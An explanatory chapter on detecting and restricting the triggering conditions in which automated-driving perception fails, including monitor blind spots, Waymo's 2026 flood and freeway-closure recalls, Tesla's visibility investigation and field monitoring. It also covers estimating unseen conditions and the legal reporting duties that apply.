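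If the car reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s², it can stop within a detection range of 50 metres from 69 km/h, or within 25 metres from 44 km/h. The car therefore needs to estimate its detector's range continuously. If the detector misses moose at every distance, driving slowly only makes the collision less severe. Driving slowly on a motorway also risks a rear-end collision.

Rejecting an uncertain output is safe only if the system has a safe fallback. If the software discards an uncertain detection of a stopped lorry, the planner treats the lane as empty, which is worse than acting on the detection. The car should slow down for uncertain objects. Strict rejection also discards many correct detections. In Patel and Jung's study, thresholds that met a 1% limit in a new condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections.

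Handing control to a person takes time. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car travelling at 100 km/h covers 278 metres in that time, so it has to recognise a fog bank at least that far ahead. The person also has to judge the situation correctly, which the remote assistant in the Austin school-bus incident did not do. A second sensor channel reacts faster than a person, but it helps only if the same condition doesn't impair it too.

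A developer can block a function in certain places or at certain times without the vehicle having to detect anything on the road. Waymo restricted its cars around flooded roads through weather-related controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Such restrictions can fail when their information is out of date. For example, a map made last week doesn't show a lane that a road crew closed tonight. Withdrawing the function entirely avoids this problem but also makes it unavailable on every trip where it would have worked well.

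### How a system recognises the condition

The most independent evidence comes from measuring the condition without relying on the learned function, using a rain sensor, a thermometer, a map or a weather service. However, each of these measures something slightly different from what matters. A rain sensor responds to drops on the windscreen but not to spray 50 metres ahead. A weather service may give one value for a whole district, several minutes late.

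Input-quality checks measure properties of the sensor data itself. For a camera, a program can calculate sharpness, contrast and the share of the image that is overexposed. For a lidar, it can count how many laser pulses return. These checks can flag data degraded by a dirty lens or low sun without identifying the cause. They can't flag an unusual object, such as a moose, on a clear day, because the image quality is good.

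Other monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data. One design uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild familiar images. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) tested this in a driving simulator in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. Their monitor predicted 77% of the cases in which the car would leave the road or crash, up to six seconds ahead.

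A monitor can also use the function's own uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. This adds little computation because those values are already available. However, this method can't catch objects that an object detector misses completely, because the detector produces no output for them whose uncertainty could be measured.

### Misses and false alarms

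Moving a monitor's threshold trades misses for false alarms. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) compared monitoring methods on an image classifier, using four sets of pictures of things it had never learned. They set each method to accept 95% of familiar pictures, so the false-alarm rate was 5%. When the monitor used the classifier's own confidence, 67% of the unfamiliar pictures got through on average. The ReAct method, which caps unusually strong signals inside the network, let through 31%.

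ReAct missed 20% of unfamiliar pictures when they showed plants and 47% when they showed textures. A team therefore can't assume that a miss rate measured on one kind of unfamiliar input, such as plants, also holds for another, such as overturned lorries. Likewise, in Patel and Jung's 2026 study of car detectors, how well uncertainty separated wrong detections from correct ones depended on the distance and the dataset.

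When a condition is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the monitor is usually right. Suppose fog is present 1% of the time, and a monitor misses 5% of it and raises a false alarm during 5% of the fog-free time. Correct alarms then take up 0.95% of the time and false alarms 4.95%, so only 16% of the time in alarm involves real fog. If passengers complain about needless stops, developers will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which causes it to miss more fog.

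Waiting for several alarms in a row filters out some of the false ones. At ten frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour. If the car reacts only after ten consecutive alarms, isolated errors no longer trigger a reaction, but the car reacts a second later. The method does little against a false alarm that persists, for example because a wet road reflects street lamps for a kilometre.

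### The cost of refusing images in Thai clinics

Rejecting inputs can cause problems outside the laboratory, as an early example from medicine shows. Google trained a network to examine photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes that can cause blindness. To avoid wrong results, the system rejected photographs it classed as too poor to grade.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines the use of such a system at 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they couldn't darken properly, a triggering condition largely absent from the carefully taken images used in development.

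More than 21% of patients may have been affected. If each patient needs one usable image per eye, and each image is refused independently of the other, 38% of patients have at least one image refused ($1 - 0.79^2$). But a badly lit room probably spoils both images, which would bring the share closer to 21%.

As its designers intended, the network didn't grade images on which it might have been wrong. But nurses had to retake photographs, and patients whose images remained unusable had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a missed day of work. Some of the refused images had only slight flaws. A dark room or a better camera would have reduced refusals without making wrong grades more likely, whereas a looser threshold would have reduced refusals but led to more errors.

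Later results were better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system found 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who reviewed the images, and gave about as many false positives. The programme still referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist because of signs of disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. In 2024 Google licensed the system to partners in Thailand and India, who planned six million free screenings over ten years.

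The clinics could tolerate many refusals because a patient whose image is refused can come back another day. A car at 100 km/h cannot postpone its decision, so it must respond to every frame.

### Monitors that share the function's blind spot

A monitor is useful to the extent that it works when the function fails. The chance that both fail together is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{function fails}) \times P(\text{monitor misses} \mid \text{function fails})$$

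Suppose a detector fails on one approach in 1,000 and a monitor misses 5% of bad conditions overall. If the two fail independently, an unguarded failure occurs once in 20,000 approaches. But if the monitor misses 60% of the conditions in which the detector fails, an unguarded failure occurs once in about 1,700. A test on ordinary foggy images would not reveal the difference. The team has to measure the monitor's miss rate on the function's own failures, which are harder to collect than ordinary foggy images.

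Such a link usually comes from shared inputs or shared training data. If a film of dust lowers the contrast of a camera image evenly, the detector may miss the car ahead while a sharpness check tuned on raindrops and mud fails to flag the problem. A network trained without moose may classify a moose as background with low uncertainty. In the stop-sign example, restricting the function was less safe than retraining it when the monitor recognised less than 75% of the fog.

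Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes using cameras while the driver stays responsible. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in which the system was on and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

The cars have software to detect degraded camera visibility and alert the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA examined, this software either didn't detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only immediately before impact. In some cases, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and the function both depended on the cameras, and they failed together.

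Tesla began work on an update to the monitor in June 2024. It judged that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes then under review. Nine crashes are too few to estimate a miss rate, and NHTSA selected them because something had gone wrong, so they cannot be used to measure how often the monitor works. However, they show that the gap was not confined to one unusual kind of weather.

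In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million cars. At this stage the agency tests and compares vehicles before deciding whether to seek a recall. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found the cars defective.

A monitor based on a different physical principle is less likely to have the same blind spot. If a lidar or radar detects a car where the camera reports an empty road, the disagreement can reveal a problem in either sensor. Software can predict glare without looking at an image by calculating the sun's position from the time, the location and the car's heading. Dust is more difficult because it can't be predicted from a map or almanac, and it can also weaken lidar signals.

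### Entering and leaving a restriction safely

Restricting the function can itself be dangerous because it changes what the car does. For example, a car that responds to a camera failure by braking to a halt in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each place the car drives, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway, and make sure the car can reach that state with the sensors that still work.

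Engineers need to decide when to lift a restriction as carefully as when to impose it. If a car slows down when visibility falls below 150 metres and speeds up as soon as it exceeds 150, patchy fog will make it change speed continually. Engineers commonly solve this by using two thresholds. For example, the car might slow down below 150 metres and return to normal speed only after visibility has stayed above 250 metres for five minutes.

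One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls concerns a car that left a safe state too early. In May, a police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction ahead looked clear, the car moved off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. The software had recognised the signal correctly but stopped applying it once the officer was out of view. The Straits Times reported that Waymo completed a software update for this on 6 November. In general, a system should not lift a restriction just because it can no longer detect the reason for it.

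Handing over to people can also fail when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and disabled traffic lights. Waymo's software was supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where everyone stops and takes turns, but many cars stayed where they were and asked for remote help. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation, reports that the remote staff were overloaded. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times, for a total of at least 53 hours, and people had to move about 60 cars by hand. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

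Stopping and asking the support team is a sensible fallback when a single car meets a confusing traffic light. In the blackout, the triggering condition affected the whole fleet at once, so a support team sized for ordinary days could not keep up. The developer needs to know how many cars may meet the condition in the same hour, as well as how often one car meets it. Waymo eventually suspended service in the city at the mayor's request. San Francisco now uses virtual boundaries to keep robotaxis away from large events.

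### Waymo's freeway restrictions

In 2026 Waymo restricted freeway driving several times because of the same triggering condition, a lane or ramp closed for roadworks. The main dates come from its filings with NHTSA, news reports of those filings, and statements by the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned work zones in Phoenix, one on the first date and five on the second |
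| From 20 April | Waymo reviews these entries and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software of all its driverless-capable cars |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to freeways |
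| 29 July | Passengers can ride on freeways again, first in Phoenix |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more entries into closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo restricts where its cars may go |
| 9 November | Three more entries |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo halts freeway rides nationwide |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 cars |

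The first 13 entries had more than one cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that the cars in Phoenix didn't recognise signs closing the ramps and drove past them. In the Bay Area, cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the work zone, or both. The priority problem resembles the school-bus fault, in which one driving rule overrode another. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that his car sped up despite construction signs and flashing lights, and that police chased it (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

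After the April entries, Waymo allowed freeway driving again once it had improved how its operations handled known closures. The May entries exposed a weakness that these improvements had not fixed. Waymo was to keep the second restriction until it had identified and addressed the root causes, a stricter condition than the first.

Waymo's June remedy combined requirements and restrictions. The new software recognised work zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only when the car detected that it might be in a work zone. Outside the software, Waymo improved its handling of planned closures and made more remote help available. It tested the changes in simulation and brought the service back gradually, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software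 fix*. In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Gizmodo, Waymo said the restored service included areas with roadworks.

Slowing down in a work zone is a mild restriction, and it works only if the car detects the work zone. A car that fails to recognise the cones does not slow down, so the restriction protects least in the cases that led to the recall.

The autumn entries began within about three months of the return. Waymo's second filing, 26E086, covers cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, while the June recall covered only the fifth. According to the filing, as quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, the change on 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. Waymo added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November, and by the 11th all 4,488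 cars had the interim remedy, as Tiền Phong reports. None of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

The DMV also described an entry by three cars on Highway 101 near Burlingame, but dated it 5 November (Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). If both dates are right, this was a separate event and probably one of the first eight. On 6 November, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

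The restriction of 6 November, which was meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, probably failed because Waymo could not always know which lanes were closed. Road agencies announce many closures in advance, but crews start early, finish late and move cones, and the police may stop traffic without notice. Where the advance information was wrong, the cars had to recognise the closure themselves, which they lacked the ability to do. Barring them from all freeways requires only a map that shows which roads are freeways.

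That certainty requires giving up a lot of service. Waymo had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, and it stopped all of them, although California's order applies only within the state (Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Rides on city streets continue, as do freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

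The DMV called the driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions. It will keep the ban until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Rivers reported that, as of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim one.

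The 24 entries aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires the number of closures the cars handled correctly. That number matters for lifting the ban too. As with the school buses, showing a failure rate below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 independent encounters without a failure. The tests with specialists on board can provide these encounters if the specialists record a failure each time they had to intervene.

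## Finding missed conditions through field monitoring

Test drives with specialists on board miss some triggering conditions, so developers also have to monitor cars in ordinary service to find them.

In 2022, ISO added Clause 13, on the operation phase, to ISO 21448. It covers what to observe and how to evaluate and resolve any issues found. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the same phase for AI systems, from collecting field data and evaluating the risk to retraining, revalidating and reapproving the system.

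### Why design and testing miss conditions

If a car encounters a certain condition once in 10 million kilometres on average, a test programme of 1 million kilometres has a 90% chance of missing it ($e^{-0.1} = 0.905$). A large fleet would soon encounter it. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At an assumed 8 kilometres per trip, its cars would encounter the condition about every two and a half weeks.

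Rare conditions are also hard to imagine in advance. CNN's *Waymo recalls software after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* (2024) describes a tow truck in Phoenix that was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup's front end stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted how the pickup would move and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both cars had the same weakness because they ran the same software, and engineers could not have fixed it in the few minutes between the collisions.

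Other conditions don't exist yet when the team trains the function. For example, a dataset from 2022 contains no vehicle that went on sale in 2026. Companies can also deploy a function in places its developers never studied, and fleets are growing fast. Tesla had 42 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in May 2026 and more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026).

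People also adapt to the function after its release, and datasets collected earlier cannot contain these reactions. Drivers who learn that robotaxis always give way may start cutting in more closely than anyone did during testing, and someone who has supervised a car for months without seeing an error may stop watching the road.

### What to record, and when

A car can't upload everything it records. Eight cameras, each recording compressed video at 20 megabits per second, together produce 72 gigabytes an hour. A fleet of 3,791 such cars driving ten hours a day would produce 2.7 million gigabytes a day. One solution is for each car to keep the last minute or so in a buffer that it continually overwrites, and to save the contents only when an event suggests an error.

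Engineers need to be able to rerun the moment from the saved clip, which requires the raw sensor data because the detector's output contains nothing about an object it missed. They also need the planned path, the state of any runtime monitor, the messages exchanged with remote staff, and the versions of the software and the map.

| Event that starts a recording | Error it can reveal | Error it misses |
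|---|---|---|
| Hard braking or swerving | An object detected late, or one that wasn't there | An object that the car never detected and happened not to hit |
| Disagreement between sensors | A vehicle that appears in the lidar data but not in the camera's | A condition that impairs both sensors |
| Takeover by a driver, or a call for remote help | A situation that the function handled badly or couldn't resolve | An error that the person also overlooked |
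| A complaint, police report or traffic citation | A wrong action that the software treated as normal | Anything that nobody saw or bothered to report |

A complaint may arrive days after the car has overwritten its buffer. Cars therefore also need a compact, longer-lasting log of at least their position, speed and detected objects.

A silent error sets off none of the car's own triggers. A driverless car that drives smoothly past a stopped school bus doesn't brake hard, its sensors may agree, and it has no driver to take over. In Austin and Atlanta, schools documented such violations, The Straits Times reported.

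A team can look for silent errors by saving random clips of ordinary driving. If an error occurs in one clip in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 clips for a 95% chance of capturing at least one example, which it then has to recognise. A program can recognise some misses by using later frames. If the detector first reports a parked car at 20 metres, the car was almost certainly there at 60 metres too, so the program can mark the earlier frames as misses. This doesn't work for an object that the detector never finds. A larger network that is too slow to run in a car may find the object in the recording, unless its training data have the same gap as the detector's.

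### One signal through the loop

Suppose a car comes up behind an empty flatbed lorry at dusk, brakes at 7 m/s² and stops 2 metres short of it. The hard braking triggers the car to save a clip of the event.

Most hard braking has an ordinary cause, such as another driver cutting in, so someone has to sort the clips. In one clip, an engineer finds that the detector reported a lorry's cab from 70 metres away but its flatbed only from 20. Hitting a flatbed can kill the people in the car, so this clip gets priority over dozens that show needless braking for plastic bags.

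The team then runs the recorded sensor data through the same software. If the detector misses the flatbed again, the engineers can vary the light and the trailer in simulation to see which changes affect detection. If it detects the flatbed this time, they should suspect a timing problem or a fault in that car, which ISO 26262 would cover.

One clip is not enough to estimate an error rate, so the team searches its stored recordings for other empty flatbeds at dusk, using the same kinds of features used to group test failures. The search must also return encounters that went well, because searching only for similar failures would overstate the error rate. Suppose it finds 40 encounters, and the detector was late in 12 of them. The rate is 30%, with a Wilson interval of 18% to 45%. None of the 12 involved hard braking, so they were saved only because the cars also save random clips.

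To evaluate the risk, suppose the fleet meets 200 empty flatbeds at dusk each week, and one late detection in 500 ends in a collision:

$$200 \times 0.3 \times \frac{1}{500} = 0.12 \text{ collisions per week}$$

That is about one collision every eight weeks. If retraining and testing take twelve weeks, the team should expect 1.4 collisions in the meantime. The one-in-500 figure is the weakest part of the estimate because it has to come from simulation, since nobody has yet seen such a collision.

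The fleet needs an interim measure. The car detects flatbeds too late to slow down for them, but it does detect the cab, so the software can treat the 15 metres behind every lorry cab as occupied. The cars will then stop oddly far behind lorries without trailers, which is a minor drawback for twelve weeks.

To fix the problem permanently, the team writes a dataset requirement for flatbeds at dusk, retrains the detector, and tests it on fresh data and for regressions. The team can lift the interim rule once the new version is approved and installed in the cars. It should also make the recording triggers more sensitive around flatbeds for a while, to check whether the late detections have stopped.

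### The flooded roads

Waymo went through a loop of this kind in 2026, after a flood swept one of its cars into a creek.

The company already knew that its cars could get stuck in floods. During a storm in Phoenix the previous September, Waymo cars with passengers got stuck in floodwater, and the company paused service for three days, according to Government Technology's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date*. In early April 2026, a few weeks after Waymo began carrying passengers in San Antonio, an empty car got stuck in high water on McCullough Avenue there.

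FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that San Antonio's airport recorded 4.42 inches (112 mm) of rain on 20 April, when two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area. Another empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, but nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

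Waymo's recall report to NHTSA describes a defect in which a car on a higher-speed road may slow but not stop when it detects a flooded lane it might not get through. Waymo left the field for the cause blank, but its description suggests that the error came after detection, in the decision about how to respond to the water. That decision is difficult because a car that stopped for every puddle would be useless in rain. Glen Chou of Georgia Tech said in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that self-driving cars typically struggle to estimate precisely how deep a puddle is.

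Waymo restricted its cars the same day. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from places and times with a raised risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. All 3,791 affected vehicles had these limits by the end of 20 April. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. On 11 May the regulator, NHTSA, told the company in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy, which was still in development.

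The interim limits failed in Atlanta later that month. A storm flooded streets before the National Weather Service had sent a flash flood advisory, and Waymo uses such alerts as one input to its weather monitoring, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026). Waymo had to recover one empty car, and the water held up a handful of others. Rachael Knudsen, one of the newspaper's journalists, was in a car that got stuck three times, and her 20-minute trip took two and a half hours. The car tried to pull over for safety into a flooded church car park, then entered a flooded road at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with more water, although cars in the other lane were getting through.

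Her account points to a different weakness from the one in the recall. In San Antonio the car detected the water and slowed down, but a car that drives into water at normal speed has probably not recognised it as a danger. Changing "slow down" to "stop" would not have helped her, and better weather alerts would not help with a burst water main. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how its cars would respond to one.

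Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and, days later, in Texas because of a forecast. Service in Atlanta resumed the following week, according to CBS News' *Waymos back on Atlanta roads after severe weather led to suspended service*. Passenger service in San Antonio resumed in September, after Waymo's cars had driven there for a few weeks without customers. By then, its alerts reacted faster to heavy rain, and its software was better at detecting floodwater and adjusting the route, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026). Waymo also told KSAT that it had audited flood-prone areas (*Are driverless cars ‘Waymo’ or way less expensive?*, 2026). It opened the service to everyone in the city on 14 October, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026).

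On 18 November heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused service there. This time the cars stopped, including one in the middle of a flooded crosswalk that other drivers had to go around, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Stopping in shallow water is far less dangerous than driving into fast-moving water, though a stopped car can block an ambulance. It's unclear whether the new software made the cars more cautious.

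Waymo had known since at least the Phoenix storm that its cars could get stuck in floods. The April flood in San Antonio showed how serious the consequences could be. If the company had searched its logs after Phoenix for cars that detected water, slowed down and drove in anyway, it might have found the weakness and introduced the April limits months earlier.

### Estimating what is still unseen

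Nobody can count the conditions that have not yet appeared, but a log of past events can indicate how often they will turn up. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, needs only two numbers. If the log holds $N$ events, and $N_1$ conditions appear in it exactly once, then

$$\text{share of future events from unseen conditions} \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

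With 500 events and 30 conditions seen once, the estimate is 6%.

To see why this works, take one event out of the log at random and treat it as the next one to happen. It comes from a condition that is missing from the rest of the log only if that condition occurred exactly once, which is true of 30 events in 500. In algebra, if condition $c$ causes a share $p_c$ of all events, the expected number of conditions seen once is $\sum_c N p_c (1-p_c)^{N-1}$. Dividing by $N$ gives

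$$\sum_c p_c (1-p_c)^{N-1}$$

which is the probability that an event comes from a condition absent from the $N-1$ events before it.

The estimate has a margin of error that also depends on $N_2$, the number of conditions seen exactly twice. A standard approximation for the 95% interval is

$$\frac{N_1}{N} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{N_1(1 - N_1/N) + 2N_2}}{N}$$

If ten conditions appear twice, the interval runs from 3.3% to 8.7%.

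Suppose the 500 events come from 10 million kilometres, or one per 20,000 kilometres. If unseen conditions cause 6% of events, they cause one about every 330,000 kilometres. Those events would continue even if the team fixed every condition in its log. The estimate doesn't show how severe they will be. It is also the same whether 60 unseen conditions each cause 0.1% of events or 6,000 each cause 0.001%.

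The method assumes that the events are independent and come from the same mix of conditions as future events. If one storm strands five cars, the five strandings are not independent, so engineers should log them as one event. If they log five, flooding no longer counts as a condition seen once, and the estimate drops even though only one storm has occurred.

The estimate also depends on how engineers sort the events. It jumps if they file each flood under its street, because nearly every flood then becomes a condition seen once, and it falls if they group floods, fog and snow as "bad weather". They therefore need to set the categories before they count. The estimate also covers only the kinds of event that the triggers catch, so the 6% excludes conditions that cause only silent errors.

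A software update changes which conditions cause errors. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, introduced the school-bus fault, and no log from July could have given the chance of that. A new city changes the mix of conditions. Suppose that 20% of events in the new city come from conditions that don't exist in the old one, and the rest follow the old pattern. The unseen share is then

$$0.20 + 0.80 \times 0.06 = 24.8\%$$

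The estimate from the old log is still 6%. After either change, the team should start a new count and treat the old estimate as a lower limit at best. The team can test the method on its own data by estimating from the first half of a log and checking how many events in the second half came from new conditions.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

The law requires different parts of this loop in different places, and some of the rules changed in 2025 or 2026.

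| Rules | Main duty | Recent change |
|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order | Report serious crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance within five days | Looser deadlines and fewer reports since June 2025 |
| UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping | Monitor safety-relevant incidents in the field, manage the gaps they reveal, and report critical ones to the approval authority | A UN working party approved a draft for automated driving systems in general in January 2026, with monitoring and reporting in service |
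| EU AI Act | Monitor high-risk AI systems after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone dies | In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products |
| US rules for medical devices | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, normally within 30 days | In September 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use |

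The American order for cars is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It applies if the system was in use during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. Companies have five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vulnerable road user is hit, according to a supporting statement by NHTSA. The earlier version gave them one day (Mayer Brown, 2025). Companies no longer have to file at least one report a month, or to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025).

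A separate US rule gives a manufacturer five working days to notify NHTSA once it has decided that a safety defect exists. In the flood case, Waymo's board decided on 24 April, and NHTSA dates the company's report 1 May, five working days later. Because the five days run from the decision rather than from the first stranded car, the rule can't make a company investigate early signals faster.

The EU AI Act leaves vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so its monitoring duties don't apply directly to a car's stop-sign detector. The FDA lets the maker of an AI medical device get a plan for future changes approved in advance. A retrained version that stays within the plan needs no new application, which shortens the last step of the loop.

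US medical rules also cover malfunctions that hurt nobody but would probably cause serious harm if they happened again. The crash order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require an operator to report a car that passes a stopped school bus, or drives into a flood and out again, without crashing.

American policy on automated vehicles is still changing. In June 2026 NHTSA withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme to evaluate such vehicles and make their safety more transparent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A month later it exempted the robotaxi maker Zoox from parts of eight safety standards, but on terms that let the agency authorise operations in stages as the technology matures (Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026)).

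### Reports that never arrive

Crash reports can expose a condition that a company has not yet dealt with. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* describes an example. In May 2024, the agency opened an investigation into Waymo, citing incident reports. Waymo later recalled its older software because the cars could hit chains, gates and similar barriers.

But a report can also omit important details. In 2023, a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged the person along the road. CNN reported that state and federal agencies found Cruise had not been open about the dragging. An engineer who reads only that the car hit someone will look for a late detection, when the more important weakness was that the car kept moving with a person trapped underneath.

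Less deliberate gaps in reporting are probably more common. The five days begin when the company learns of the crash, and it may not learn for a long time if a privately owned car doesn't send it data. A company that monitors its cars well will also report more crashes than one that doesn't, so it may look more dangerous. Ending duplicate reports reduces paperwork, but regulators lose the chance to compare two companies' accounts of the same crash.

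Under-reporting can also make the Good–Turing estimate too low. If strange events are less likely to be reported than ordinary ones, for instance because nobody knows how to classify them, the log contains too few conditions seen only once.

### Who bears the risk of discovery

Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi, but other people on the road, such as a child getting off a school bus, never agreed to help find its weaknesses. They bear part of the risk, while the developer gains the knowledge.

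The usual defence of deploying the cars now is that they already prevent more harm than they cause. The Los Angeles Times reported that Waymo's cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, based on Waymo's data from 170 million driverless miles. If that is right, keeping the cars off the road until nobody can find more triggering conditions would lead to more injuries, because people would drive instead.

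This is a good argument against waiting for perfection, but it doesn't justify leaving a risk that the developer could easily have removed. Although a pickup towed backwards at an angle is hard to foresee, flooded roads were a known problem. The developer took less than a day to introduce limits in April and could have done so just as easily in March.

Developers can also shift some of the risk back to themselves. Waymo ran its cars in San Antonio for weeks without passengers before readmitting them, which protected passengers but not cyclists or others nearby. A company entering a new city could start with strict limits on weather and speed, and relax them only as new conditions become a smaller share of the events it logs. The limits would reduce the public's risk, though the company would lose fares while they were in place.
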